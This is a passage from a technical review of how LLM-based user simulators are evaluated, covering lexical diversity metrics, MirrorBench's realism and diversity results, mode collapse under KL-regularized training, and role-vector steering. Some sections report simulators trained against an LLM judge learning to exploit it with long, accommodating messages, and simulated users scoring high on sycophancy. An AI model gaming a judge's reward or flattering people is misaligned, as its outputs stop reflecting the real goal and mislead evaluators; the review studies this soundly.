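This dispute may not matter much for simulated users, because the shortest texts in Bestgen's tests had 60 words. In the commercial conversations of *Screen Before You Serve*, the median real customer wrote 19 words in total, which is too short for a window of 50 words or a sample of 42. If the window or sample shrinks to the length of the text, both measures become the plain TTR. Hathidara and colleagues acknowledge that this happens to MATTR on QULAC, one of their search collections, where conversations average two turns. A simulator that writes longer messages than real users will then tend to score as less diverse simply because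 its messages are longer.

K can be computed for a text of any length, but it is erratic in short texts. If one word occurs twice in a text of six words and all the others occur once, K is 556. In a text of 100 words, the same single repetition gives a K of 2. MirrorBench flags texts as unstable only if they have fewer than five tokens, a very low threshold. It also counts GPT-4o's word pieces rather than whole words, so a misspelling can add several new types and make a careless typist's vocabulary look large.

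Another weakness of MATTR in short texts is that words near the beginning and end count for less because they fall into fewer windows. Bestgen (2025), in *Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, shows this with a five-word text in which four words are identical. With a window of three, the score is 0.44 if the odd word comes first or last and 0.67 if it is in the middle. In a conversation with an assistant, these underweighted words are often a greeting and a thank-you. MATTR also misses repetition beyond its window. If a customer pastes the same complaint again 60 words later, the repetition affects HD-D and K but not MATTR with a window of 50.

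Scores are comparable only if they are calculated with the same settings. In the six-word example, HD-D drops from 0.867 to 0.75 when the sample size goes from two to three, and Bestgen found that such changes can also alter which of two texts scores higher. *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D*, an earlier validation study, advises researchers to use several measures together. Even together, these measures would cover only repetition, one of the seven dimensions of lexical diversity listed in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025).

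All three measures also ignore which words the user chose. "Cancel cancel flight now flight cancel" gets the same scores as "yes yes no please no yes" because the pattern of repetition is the same. The scores can therefore show whether a simulated user repeats itself within a conversation more than people do, for instance by restating its whole goal in every message, but not whether the next simulated user will say the same things.

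### Zero as the target

A simulator that wrote random words would have an HD-D close to 1, so the highest possible score is the wrong target. MirrorBench instead compares each simulated user with the real users in the same dataset. If $m(\mathbf{t})$ is the score of a simulated user's text, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the real users' scores, then the human-anchored z-score is

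$$z = \frac{m(\mathbf{t}) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A z of 0 means that the text is as varied as the average real user's. A positive z means more variety on MATTR and HD-D, but more repetition on K. MirrorBench averages the z-scores of individual conversations. An average of +1 on HD-D is as far from matching real users as −1.

However, the average can miss differences between simulators. Suppose real users have a mean HD-D of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and two simulators each produce three conversations.

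| | HD-D scores | z-scores | Average z | Standard deviation of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulator B | 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | −2, 0, 2 | 0 | 2 |

Both simulators hit the target of zero exactly, but only B's users differ from each other. The real users' own z-scores have a standard deviation of 1, so A varies too little and B varies too much. MirrorBench records a simulator's standard deviation but uses it to calculate a confidence interval for the average, and the target applies only to the average. Simulator A's confidence interval would have zero width, so the simulator with no variety would look like the most certain match to real users.

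Checking that the standard deviation is close to 1 would catch both of these simulators, but not one that alternates between two fixed transcripts with HD-D scores of 0.75 and 0.85, whose z-scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. The z-score is also less sensitive when texts are short. If real users write only a few words each, their scores vary more by chance, which increases $\sigma$ and moves every simulator's z-score towards zero.

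### Differences between conversations with the same goal

The simulator with two transcripts is easy to detect by comparing its conversations with each other. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in both together. "Cancel my flight please" and "I need to cancel my flight" share three of their seven distinct words, so their overlap is 0.43 and their difference is 0.57.

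*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), which introduced UserLM, measures first-turn diversity by sampling 2,000 opening messages from each simulator and comparing them in pairs using the Jaccard index. This index normally measures overlap, but the paper treats higher values as more diverse, so the published figures must be measures of difference. Real users scored 94.01%, the larger version of UserLM 94.55%, GPT-4o 74.42% and GPT-4o-mini 66.10%.

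Naous and colleagues introduce this measure by remarking that real users can express the same request in many ways. However, the 2,000 messages seem to come from many different requests. Questions about sights in Algeria and about antihistamines will share few words whoever writes them, so a simulator with only one phrasing for each goal could still score well.

The simulators can still be usefully compared with each other, since they all write openings for the same kind of goal. GPT-4o's lower score suggests that its simulated users open in similar ways whatever they want, though length may explain some of the gap, because longer messages are more likely to share words such as "the" and "can". The target should again be the human score, and a simulator that scored 99% would be further from real users than UserLM is.

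*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) uses another measure of overlap, Self-BLEU, which compares the wording of each simulated conversation with that of all the others. A lower score means less similar wording. Self-BLEU has the same limitation here because the 700 conversations in that test have different tasks.

To measure variation with the goal held fixed, Naous and colleagues ran each of 65 maths and programming tasks ten times with every simulator. They sampled with enough randomness for the runs to diverge, which is essential for this kind of test. MirrorBench sets the randomness to zero, so repeating a conversation there would tell a tester very little about how much the simulator can vary. For each task, Naous and colleagues reduced the user's words to their dictionary forms and averaged the Jaccard index over all 45 pairs of runs:

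$$\text{Unigram difference} = 1 - \frac{1}{45}\sum_{i<j}\frac{|C_i \cap C_j|}{|C_i \cup C_j|}$$

Here $C_i$ is the set of different words the user wrote in run $i$. The researchers also measured how much the number of turns varied between the ten runs and how often the user made a demand that was not in the goal.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram difference | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
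| Variance in number of turns | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Average shortest and longest run, in turns | 3.7–5.7 | 4.0–5.4 | 2.1–6.7 |
| Runs with an added demand | 9.5% | 1.1% | 43.8% |

In one task, the user wants a Python function that sorts the numbers from 1 to 9 in a list, reverses them and replaces them with their names. In all three published GPT-4o runs, the user asks for the sorting, then says to "flip" the list, then asks for names from One to Nine. UserLM's users vary more. One tells the assistant to ignore numbers outside the range, and another says to keep only those inside it. One also asks for a particular sorting algorithm, which the goal doesn't mention.

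Some of UserLM's variety may come from the experimental setup. The model often began its messages with "I", "You" or "Here", so Naous and colleagues blocked those words at the start of a message. They also discarded messages that exactly repeated an earlier one. Both filters probably increase the measured difference in wording. They also prevented UserLM from ending conversations, so the variation in the number of turns doesn't show whether its users would give up at different points, as real users do.

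The percentage of runs with an added demand is not really a measure of diversity, because a simulator that added the same demand in every run would score 100%. Added demands may also be errors. In τ-bench, for example, a simulated customer who invents an extra demand can make the stored outcome wrong.

A bigger gap in this experiment is that no people did the same tasks. UserLM, at 0.71, is clearly more varied than GPT-4o, at 0.40, but these scores don't show which is closer to real users. A human comparison would need several people to attempt each goal.

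Without a human reference, it is easy to produce variety for its own sake. *CultureConverse* (2026), a test of culturally appropriate assistance in East and Southeast Asia, adds a style instruction before every simulated message and tells the simulator to open each message with different words from all its earlier ones in the conversation. This is a sensible way to break up formulaic dialogue, and it should raise most of the scores described so far. But real people begin one message after another with "ok" or "and", so the rule about openings could also make the simulated users less realistic.

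Measures of overlap between runs are most useful for interpreting repeated tests. If the simulated user says almost the same words in ten runs of a goal, the developer has roughly repeated one test ten times, and a statistic such as pass^k mostly reflects the assistant's randomness. The measures don't show whether differences in wording matter. Replacing "flip" with "reverse" changes the score as much as replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday", although only the second change alters the assistant's task.

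### The range of behaviour across users

A tester also needs to know whether the simulated users, as a group, behave in as many ways as the real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared real people with simulated versions of them. GPT-4o received each person's demographic details, stated values and preferences for AI behaviour, then talked to the same four assistants in the same four domains, including emotional wellbeing. The researchers converted the users' messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and measured the distances between the embeddings.

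*PRISM-X* calculates two kinds of distance between conversations. Within-user diversity is the distance between one user's conversations in different domains, and across-user diversity is the distance between two users' conversations in the same domain. Real people were more diverse than simulated users on both measures, and the gap in across-user diversity was very large. Its Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 if two sets of distances have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all, was above 0.90 in every domain. The difference was greatest for emotional wellbeing, where the real conversations varied most and the simulated ones stayed close together.

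Embeddings can match messages that mean the same thing in different words, which word counts cannot. But they mix what users talk about with how users behave. The participants could choose their own subjects within each domain. The simulated users favoured general policy debates such as remote work and universal basic income, while only real people brought up abortion or immigration to the UK. In a customer-service test, the goal fixes the subject, so two customers who want to cancel a flight will probably have similar embeddings even if one is patient and the other is furious.

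Vocabulary is even less useful for finding impatient, vague or mistaken users. An impatient customer may leave after one unhelpful reply, so there are no further words to count. "Any news?" is impatient if it is sent ten seconds after the last message, but not if it is sent a day later. A vague message can be as varied as a precise one. "It's not working" and "replace cracked screen" each have three different words. Telling whether a customer who writes "I ordered it on 3 March" is mistaken requires checking the shop's records.

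Conversely, a thousand patient, well-informed customers could ask for the same cancellation in a thousand different ways. The simulator would score well for differences in wording, but the assistant would never have to deal with a customer who gives the wrong date. Hathidara and colleagues recognise this limit in their own measures, which they say do not fully represent behaviours such as correcting a misunderstanding or taking the initiative.

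Finding these users requires reading each message in context and describing what the user is doing, which a language model can do at scale. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), for example, uses a model to describe each user on six aspects of behaviour, such as how they make requests, and then compares the real and simulated populations. This kind of comparison can show that a test is missing vague customers, if the descriptions are accurate and the real conversations come from a similar service. However, it can also show that a simulation has the right number of vague customers when none of them sounds like a person.

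## Do realism and diversity scores disagree in practice?

Realism and diversity scores disagree, though less than the main experiment on the question, MirrorBench, suggests. Hathidara and colleagues at SAP Labs first published it in January 2026. They used an LLM judge to score simulated conversations for realism, and scored the same conversations for the variety of words within each user's messages.

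### The MirrorBench experiment

Of the 795 real conversations, 195 come from ChatbotArena and 200 from OASST1, both of which contain general requests to chatbots. The other 400 come equally from two search collections, ClariQ and QULAC. Hathidara and colleagues kept only English conversations and sampled across lengths or topics so that no single kind would dominate.

The simulator received a goal drawn from the real conversation and an instruction to match the length, tone and specificity of real users' messages. GPT-4o played the assistant and followed the original transcript unless the simulator departed from what the real user wrote. Each simulated conversation had as many turns as the real one. These controls were meant to put the simulator and the real user in the same situation, so that differences in their scores would come from how they write. Hathidara and colleagues inspected samples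 by hand and found that fewer than 1% had drifted from the original conversation. One drawback of fixing the number of turns is that no simulated user could lose patience and leave early.

Five of the six simulators were general-purpose models with a prompt: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, plus Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since superseded all five. The sixth, USP (User Simulator with Implicit Profiles), is a trained simulator from *Know You First and Be You Better* (2025). Each of its user profiles is a short description that combines facts, such as age, location and task details, with characteristics such as language style and personality traits. USP is designed to produce users who are diverse as well as authentic and consistent. But profiles mainly make users differ from one another, and MirrorBench's vocabulary measures cannot detect those differences.

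Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on a modified MirrorBench that replayed the original assistant's replies word for word instead of generating new ones. Averaged across the benchmark's measures, GPT-5.4 scored 0.536 and Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, scored 0.547. The difference is too small to mean much, but a newer and larger model evidently doesn't automatically do better on this test. Because these scores are averages, they also don't show whether realism and diversity still disagree.

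### Too varied on ClariQ, too repetitive on QULAC

Hathidara and colleagues report that the realism results, judged by Claude 4 Sonnet, are much the same on every dataset. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet seem most human, GPT-4o is usually somewhat behind, and GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 come last. The vocabulary results depend much more on the dataset. The table also includes Sun and colleagues' counts of messages per user.

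| Dataset | Messages per user | Simulators' vocabulary diversity |
|---|---|---|
| ChatbotArena | 1 in 173 conversations, up to 12 in the other 22 | Fairly close to real users' |
| OASST1 | 1 to 3 | Fairly close to real users' |
| ClariQ | 4 | Above real users' for several simulators, especially Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 |
| QULAC | 1 | Below real users' for every simulator |

The QULAC result holds even for Gemini and Claude, which both score close to the maximum on Rubric-and-Reason there. A developer who chose Claude for its realism would get a simulator whose vocabulary is too varied for one search collection and, apparently, too repetitive for the other.

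The QULAC half of this finding is weak because the texts are short. Each user writes one message, and the whole conversation, including the assistant's question, averages 93 characters. At that length, MATTR and HD-D both become the plain type-token ratio, and most short replies score at or near the maximum. For example, if a real user writes "just the history of it", they get a ratio of 1 and a K of 0, the best possible scores. A simulator that writes "I'm mainly interested in the history of the company" gets 0.89 and 247 because it used "the" twice.

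The second reply is not repetitive. If simulators write even slightly longer replies than real users, they will tend to score lower on all three measures, so length may explain much of the QULAC result. Hathidara and colleagues nevertheless take the lower scores as a sign that simulators write more templated replies than people do. Templated replies reuse phrases from one conversation to the next, and these measures can't detect that because none of them compares conversations.

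Length is a less likely explanation for ClariQ, because writing more normally lowers the type-token ratio. Sun and colleagues print a ClariQ conversation in which the user wants pictures of flowering plants. The real user starts with "tell me more flowering plants", answers the next question with "no", and then asks for pictures twice in nearly the same words. GPT-5.4 asks for pictures immediately and keeps adding details, such as that size doesn't matter. Counting whole words in the two users' messages gives these results:

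| | Real user | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Words written | 24 | 45 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Different words expected in a sample of 24 | 14 | 16.3 |
| Yule's K (lower is more varied) | 417 | 365 |

The type-token ratio makes the real user's wording look more varied only because they wrote about half as much. In samples of equal length, GPT-5.4 uses more different words, and K gives the same result. This is one conversation, with a model that Hathidara and colleagues did not test, but it shows how a simulator can exceed human diversity just by wording its messages more carefully than a person typing into a search box. If Claude and GPT-5 also wrote more than the real ClariQ users, they exceeded human diversity on MATTR despite a bias against them.

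### Disagreement is different from a trade-off

Hathidara and colleagues describe a "tension" between realism and diversity, scores that are "partially decoupled", and, in their conclusion, "a consistent realism-diversity trade-off". The last claim is much stronger than the others, because two scores disagree if they rank simulators differently, whereas a trade-off means that improving one score makes the other worse. A developer would then have to decide how much realism to give up for diversity.

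Gemini 2.5 Pro's results count against the stronger claim because it shares the lead on both measures, with Claude on realism and with GPT-4o on matching human vocabulary diversity. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B do badly on both. Only Claude and GPT-4o do well on one measure but not the other, where each falls in the middle.

If we treat each pair as tied, the rank correlation between the two orders is 0.75 for the five prompted models. A trade-off should produce a negative correlation. Five models are far too few to establish a positive correlation, since a random order would agree at least this well one time in six. But the results fit a weak relationship, or none, much better than a trade-off.

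Any trade-off between realism and diversity may be avoidable. Real users meet both criteria by definition, since their average z-score is 0 and a judge comparing real users with other real users should pick each side half the time. A simulator that reproduced real users perfectly would meet both criteria too. A trade-off could therefore exist only among imperfect simulators, for example if every available way of making a model sound more natural also moved its vocabulary further from the human level.

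To test whether changing a model's diversity affects its realism, an experimenter would have to vary one model's prompt or sampling randomness in steps and measure both properties at each step. MirrorBench mainly compares different models at a single setting. Claude and GPT-4o differ in so many ways that we can't infer from their scores how adjusting Claude's vocabulary would affect its realism.

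Evidence from other studies also suggests that realism and diversity can improve together. In *PRISM-X*, simulated users varied much less from one another than real people did and were also less natural, so their lower diversity did not make them more realistic. On a ten-point scale for sycophancy, meaning how readily users agreed with the assistant and praised its replies, real people averaged 1.18 and simulated users 3.41. Ninety percent of the real people received the lowest possible score.

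*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) cites an evaluation in which base models, given examples of the desired style, performed as well as post-trained models and kept their diversity. If that result holds for user simulators in general, they can regain some of the missing diversity without performing worse.

The same paper cites evidence of a different conflict, between a judge's score and resemblance to real users. When researchers trained a simulator to earn high scores from a judge, the simulator learned to exploit the judge, and the probability it assigned to real people's replies fell. This conflict can arise even when diversity is not a goal.

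### Disagreement among the realism measures

Calling the problem a conflict between realism and diversity also assumes that the realism measures agree with one another. Hathidara and colleagues say that they do, and that this shows a stable ranking of simulators. But in their results table, GPT-4o ranks above Claude 4 Sonnet on GTEval for all four datasets, although Claude has the higher pairwise win rate on ChatbotArena.

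Claude 4 Sonnet was the judge for both measures. Favoring its own writing could explain its high win rate, but should also have raised its GTEval score. A likelier explanation is that GTEval measures similarity to one person, while a simulator can win the pairwise comparison by writing in a style the judge treats as typical of users, even if the real user was atypical.

Part of this disagreement disappears if we judge the win rate by its distance from 0.5, because GPT-4o then does better on both measures. The same correction removes a similar disagreement in the experiment where Claude received only a topic on ClariQ instead of a full goal. Its win rate rose further from 0.5 and its GTEval score fell, so Claude did better on both measures with the full goal. The GTEval evidence is weak, though, because the fall of 0.024 is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs on ChatbotArena.

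The correction also removes some of the conflict between realism and diversity. On ClariQ, Claude's win rate is too high, its vocabulary is too varied, and the judge rated its style quite unlike the real users' (a GTEval score of 0.213). These results are consistent if Claude writes more fluently than the real users and the judge treats fluency as a human trait. They seem to conflict only if a win rate above 0.5 counts as a success. Rubric-and-Reason has no 0.5 target, so the correction doesn't explain why simulators that score well on it can have the wrong vocabulary diversity.

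Individual conversations show larger disagreements than the averages do. In one ChatbotArena conversation that Sun and colleagues print, the real user asks in 13 words for five bullet points of tips on starting a remote job. GPT-5.4, simulating this user, uses 29 words to ask for "concise, practical tips". The simulated user scores 0.89 on GTEval and 1 on Rubric-and-Reason, but 0 on the pairwise measure, so the judge considered it realistic and similar to the real user but still preferred the real one. Its vocabulary scores are also close to the real user's, with a MATTR of 0.94 versus 0.95. Sun and colleagues attribute the pairwise result to the missing request for exactly five points, but the politeness and length of the simulated message seem at least as likely to explain it.

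In another example, from OASST1, the real user asks why lightning strikes, then asks for the answer again in terms an eight-year-old would understand. GPT-5.4, simulating this user, opens with "Can you make it even simpler" before the assistant has explained anything. Few people would start a conversation this way, yet the simulated user gets 0.82 on GTEval and a perfect score on Rubric-and-Reason, and only the pairwise measure gives it a 0.

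The pairwise measure isn't necessarily the best one in general. In the conversation about flowering plants, the simulated user wins the pairwise comparison outright, although it states what it wants from the beginning and the real user gets there gradually. Its GTEval score is lower, at 0.69, which Sun and colleagues attribute to this difference in the early turns. For a developer testing whether an assistant can handle vague requests, that difference matters more than whether the simulated user sounds human.

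### Robustness and limits

Hathidara and colleagues repeated the main comparison on all four datasets with GPT-4o as the judge. They report that Gemini and Claude stayed at the top for realism and GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B at the bottom. Scores were generally higher, especially on Rubric-and-Reason, and the gaps between simulators were smaller. This is evidence that the broad order doesn't depend on Claude judging its own output, although it doesn't show that either model judges realism accurately.

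They also tried Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant on ChatbotArena. Realism scores changed only slightly, and the order of the simulators changed once, on GTEval. But in 173 of these 195 conversations (89%), the user writes only one message, before the assistant has said anything. The judge is also told to ignore the assistant's messages, so changing the assistant could hardly affect the scores for those conversations. ClariQ, where every user replies to three questions, would have been a much harder test.

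Realism scores for three simulators stayed nearly constant across five repetitions with different random seeds. These repetitions and the change of assistant both tested realism scores on ChatbotArena, where vocabulary diversity was already fairly close to the human level, so they give little evidence of whether the larger differences on ClariQ and QULAC are stable. Some of the vocabulary results are also imprecise, particularly for Yule's K, because many users wrote so little.

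Hathidara and colleagues acknowledge that judges may favour certain model families or depend on the wording of their prompts, and that their control comparisons don't remove every bias. They also list as limits the mostly fixed assistant, the small number of repetitions and the reliance on four mainly English datasets. These datasets consist of chatbot requests and search queries, so MirrorBench doesn't show how realism and vocabulary diversity are related in tests like τ-bench, where a customer might have an order to exchange and the assistant can change the shop's records.

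## Why can a realistic simulator lack diversity, and a diverse one realism?

An LLM judge that reads one conversation at a time gives it the same score whether the simulator's other users are identical or all different. The simulator's realism score is the average of these separate scores. If a share $p_i$ of its conversations have a user of kind $i$, and the judge gives that kind $r_i$, then

$$\bar r = \sum_i p_i r_i$$

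Suppose half of a company's customers are patient and half are abrupt, and the judge gives the patient ones 0.9 and the abrupt ones 0.7. The real customers average 0.8, and so does a simulator with the same mixture. A simulator that writes only patient customers averages 0.9, the highest average possible, because any abrupt customer would lower it.

In one Turing test, judges took a GPT model for the human in 70% of comparisons. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* argues that the way to win such a test is to give the most human-sounding reply every time, whereas real people vary and so lose some comparisons.

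A target win rate of 0.5 removes the reward for beating real people but still doesn't require diversity. If there are three equally common kinds of user, and the judge always prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, a simulator that writes only the second kind will win a third of its comparisons with randomly chosen real users, tie a third and lose a third. Counting each tie as half a win, its win rate is 0.5.

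### Optimising for the judge's score

Developers can train a simulator by reinforcement learning, with the judge's score $r$ as the reward. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, so that training maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the simulator writes conversation $y$. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the simulator hasn't changed, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best solution. With a multiplier $\lambda$ to make the probabilities add up to 1, the derivative for each conversation must be zero:

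$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Training therefore multiplies the frequency of each kind of user by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table shows the effect on the patient and abrupt customers if the starting model writes equal numbers of each. The last column is 1 divided by the chance that two random users are of the same kind, a measure from *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026).

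| Penalty β | Patient customers | Average judge score | Effective number of kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.82 | 1.93 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 0.88 | 1.27 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 0.90 | 1.04 |

Between the last two rows, the judge's score rises by only 0.02, but the share of abrupt customers falls from 12% to 2%. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress that this loss of diversity comes from correctly solving the problem as stated, not from a fault in the training algorithm. A larger penalty slows the loss, but only by keeping the simulator close to its starting point.

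The starting point matters even if the judge is perfectly fair. When two kinds of user get the same score, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the same for both, so the ratio between them doesn't change. A model that starts with 95 patient customers for every 5 abrupt ones will keep that ratio at any $\beta$.

The formula is exact, but it describes only the end point of ideal training and doesn't predict which users a judge will prefer. Training with a judge that favored abrupt customers would produce a simulator with too many of them. Experiments are needed to determine whether simulators become too narrow in practice, and in which direction.

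### Post-training as a cause

Most prompted simulators start from a model that has already been through this kind of optimisation, because post-training rewards the answers that people prefer. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people prefer typical text. In its analysis of 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had found equally correct, the answer to which a base model gave the higher probability tended to be rated more helpful.

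If the reward includes a bonus of $\alpha \log \pi_0(y)$ for typical text, the solution above raises the starting probabilities to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$. With a power of 2, a 70:30 split between two equally good answers becomes 84:16. The preference for typical text seems real, but it may be partly justified because a more typical answer can also be clearer.

Zhang and colleagues also measured diversity at each stage of post-training for Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model with published checkpoints. They had it continue poems and scored the average difference in meaning between continuations. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after fine-tuning on example answers, then to 10.8% after training on preferences. The larger drop came in the first stage, which uses no reward, so the formula can explain at most part of the loss of diversity.

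The persona-mixture paper found that the pattern seen in poems also occurs in conversations. It compared base models with their post-trained versions on five collections of real dialogue, including Reddit threads, WildChat and MultiWOZ (conversations in which people book restaurants and trains). At a given point in each conversation, every model wrote the next message eight times.

The table shows results for two of the models. The Vendi score estimates how many of the eight messages differ in meaning. MAUVE compares all the simulated messages with all the real ones, and is 1 if the two sets are indistinguishable.

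| | Vendi, base | Vendi, post-trained | MAUVE, base | MAUVE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, Reddit | 6.4 | 4.1 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, WildChat | 6.1 | 4.0 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MultiWOZ | 4.9 | 2.6 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, Reddit | 6.2 | 5.1 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, WildChat | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, MultiWOZ | 5.1 | 3.9 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

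The Vendi score, a measure of diversity, was lower after post-training for all six pairs of models with full results, in all five collections. Resemblance to real messages also fell, except for the two Qwen2.5 models on MultiWOZ, whose post-trained versions were slightly closer to real users despite being far less varied. On WildChat, Mistral's post-trained version repeated fewer two-word phrases than its base model, even though its messages were closer to one another in meaning.

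This is good evidence that post-training makes simulated users less diverse, at least for open models of 7 to 24 billion parameters. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the base models were prompted with a transcript ending in a speaker label, while the post-trained ones had instructions to act as the user. But these are the usual ways to prompt each kind of model, so a developer would probably see much the same difference.

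Post-trained models also keep some habits of an assistant. In one travel-planning task from the paper, the user has ten private preferences and the assistant opens by asking how the user is. The real user and the base model both reply that they are fine. The post-trained model replies that it is in town for the day and looking for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Post-trained models mentioned 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message on average, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. The labelling of preferences probably exaggerates the gap, since post-trained models copy the wording of their instructions, which makes the preferences easier to recognise.

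The paper proposes a "tandem" in which a base model writes several candidate messages and a post-trained model picks one without editing it. On WildChat, the tandem with Mistral's base model had a MAUVE score of 0.97, the same as the base model alone. But its Vendi score was only 5.1, compared with 6.0 for the base model alone and 5.5 for Mistral's post-trained version. Choosing the best candidate each time evidently reduces variety even without editing, as expected from the averaging argument.

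### Steering a model towards the user's role

*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* looks for these assistant habits inside a model. The researchers had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. They then subtracted the model's average activations for the assistant's view from its average activations for the user's view. The result is a direction in the model's activations called the user role vector. Adding this vector to the activations while the model writes is called steering.

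Steering had a large effect on style. When the model was not instructed to act as a user, an LLM judge scored its requests 1.5 out of 5 for brevity, informality and gradual disclosure. The strongest steering raised the score to 3.8, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to about 1. Thirty people rated 200 requests on the same three scales, and their average rating rose from 2.23 to 3.77 with steering. The raters were told what counted as a high score, so their ratings confirm that the requests became shorter and more casual, but not necessarily that they became more realistic.

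The steered model can go wrong in longer conversations. Researchers had it play a student in maths tutoring sessions and checked its messages for four behaviours. The table gives the percentage of messages that showed each one.

| | Real students | No steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7 | 39.4 | 57.2 |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5 | 3.6 | 18.9 |
| Mistake | 9.7 | 12.7 | 24.7 |
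| Clarification question | 37.1 | 75.1 | 73.2 |

Steering brought misunderstandings close to the real rate but produced far too many mistakes and too much doubt. The judge's rating of similarity to the real student rose only from 2.61 to 2.73 out of 5, and all the gain came from writing style.

Steering also made users' individual profiles less clear. When the prompt described how a particular student wrote, steering lowered the similarity score from 3.49 to 3.20. A judge ranked four versions of each conversation by how clearly they expressed the student's profile, and the most strongly steered version came last in 38% of cases, more often than any other. Pushing every user in the same direction can therefore make each one sound more like a generic user, at the expense of their individual traits. The study didn't measure variety between users directly, but weaker profiles should reduce it.

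The study can't show that post-training created the assistant habits, because the researchers didn't extract a role vector from a base model. It does show that a post-trained model can write much more like a user than it does by default. *Verbalized Sampling* found something similar without editing the model's activations. Zhang and colleagues simulated people whom a persuader asks to donate to charity. They asked the model for several replies at once, each with a probability, and picked one. The donation amounts became closer to real people's, but the wording stayed too complex.

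### Training a simulator to satisfy a judge

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman trained a small Qwen model to write the next message in everyday conversations. In one version, an LLM judge compared each message with what the person really said and rewarded it for similar meaning and complete information. In another, the model learned to give the real messages a higher probability. The researchers tried both versions with and without letting the model reason before replying.

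| | Average log-probability of real messages | Win rate against real messages |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 0 |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0 |
| Probability of real messages | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Probability of real messages, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The win rates come from two annotators who compared 100 simulated messages with real ones without knowing which was which. The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it, while the simulator got worse by both measures in the table. It wrote long, accommodating messages full of needless affirmation. One likely reason is that the simulator can't predict for certain what the person will say, and a long message that covers several possibilities is more likely to include it.

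The penalty in this experiment was also tiny, with $\beta = 0.001$. At the theoretical optimum, a 0.01-point lead in the judge's score would multiply one message's frequency relative to another's by about 22,000.

This shows that training against a judge can make a simulator less realistic. It is weaker evidence about diversity, which the study didn't measure. The judge was another copy of the same three-billion-parameter model and presumably easy to exploit. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* used a much larger judge for training and a different one for the final scores, which should catch tricks that work on only one judge. Both judges received the user's history, so the best-scoring message differs from user to user. By the averaging argument, training then no longer favours one kind of user for everybody, though it still favours one kind of message for each user.

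Training on the probability of real messages doesn't have this problem, because a model that never writes abrupt messages gives real ones a very low probability. Skobelev and colleagues prove a related limit. If $C$ is the chance that two independent replies to the same prompt are identical, then for real replies $p$ and simulated replies $q$

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

A simulator with a small enough divergence from real users must therefore have roughly the right diversity. But the divergence adds up over a conversation. At 0.01 per token, it reaches 2 after 200 tokens, and the formula then no longer limits how much the simulator can differ from real users.

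In their experiments, three of four post-trained models gave matching answers to survey questions more often than real respondents did, typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as often. On programming problems, some models were more repetitive than human programmers and others were more varied. Fine-tuning on human answers brought the models closer to human variety, whether they had been too repetitive or too varied. Post-training therefore usually makes a model's answers too similar, but not on every task.

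### What a summarised goal leaves out

The user goal may also remove differences between users. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* reduces each real conversation to a short description of its main task, such as creating a resume for an accounts assistant position. One person might have pasted in an old resume and complained about every draft, while another might have asked two vague questions and left. If both conversations produce the same description, the simulator receives no information that distinguishes the two people.

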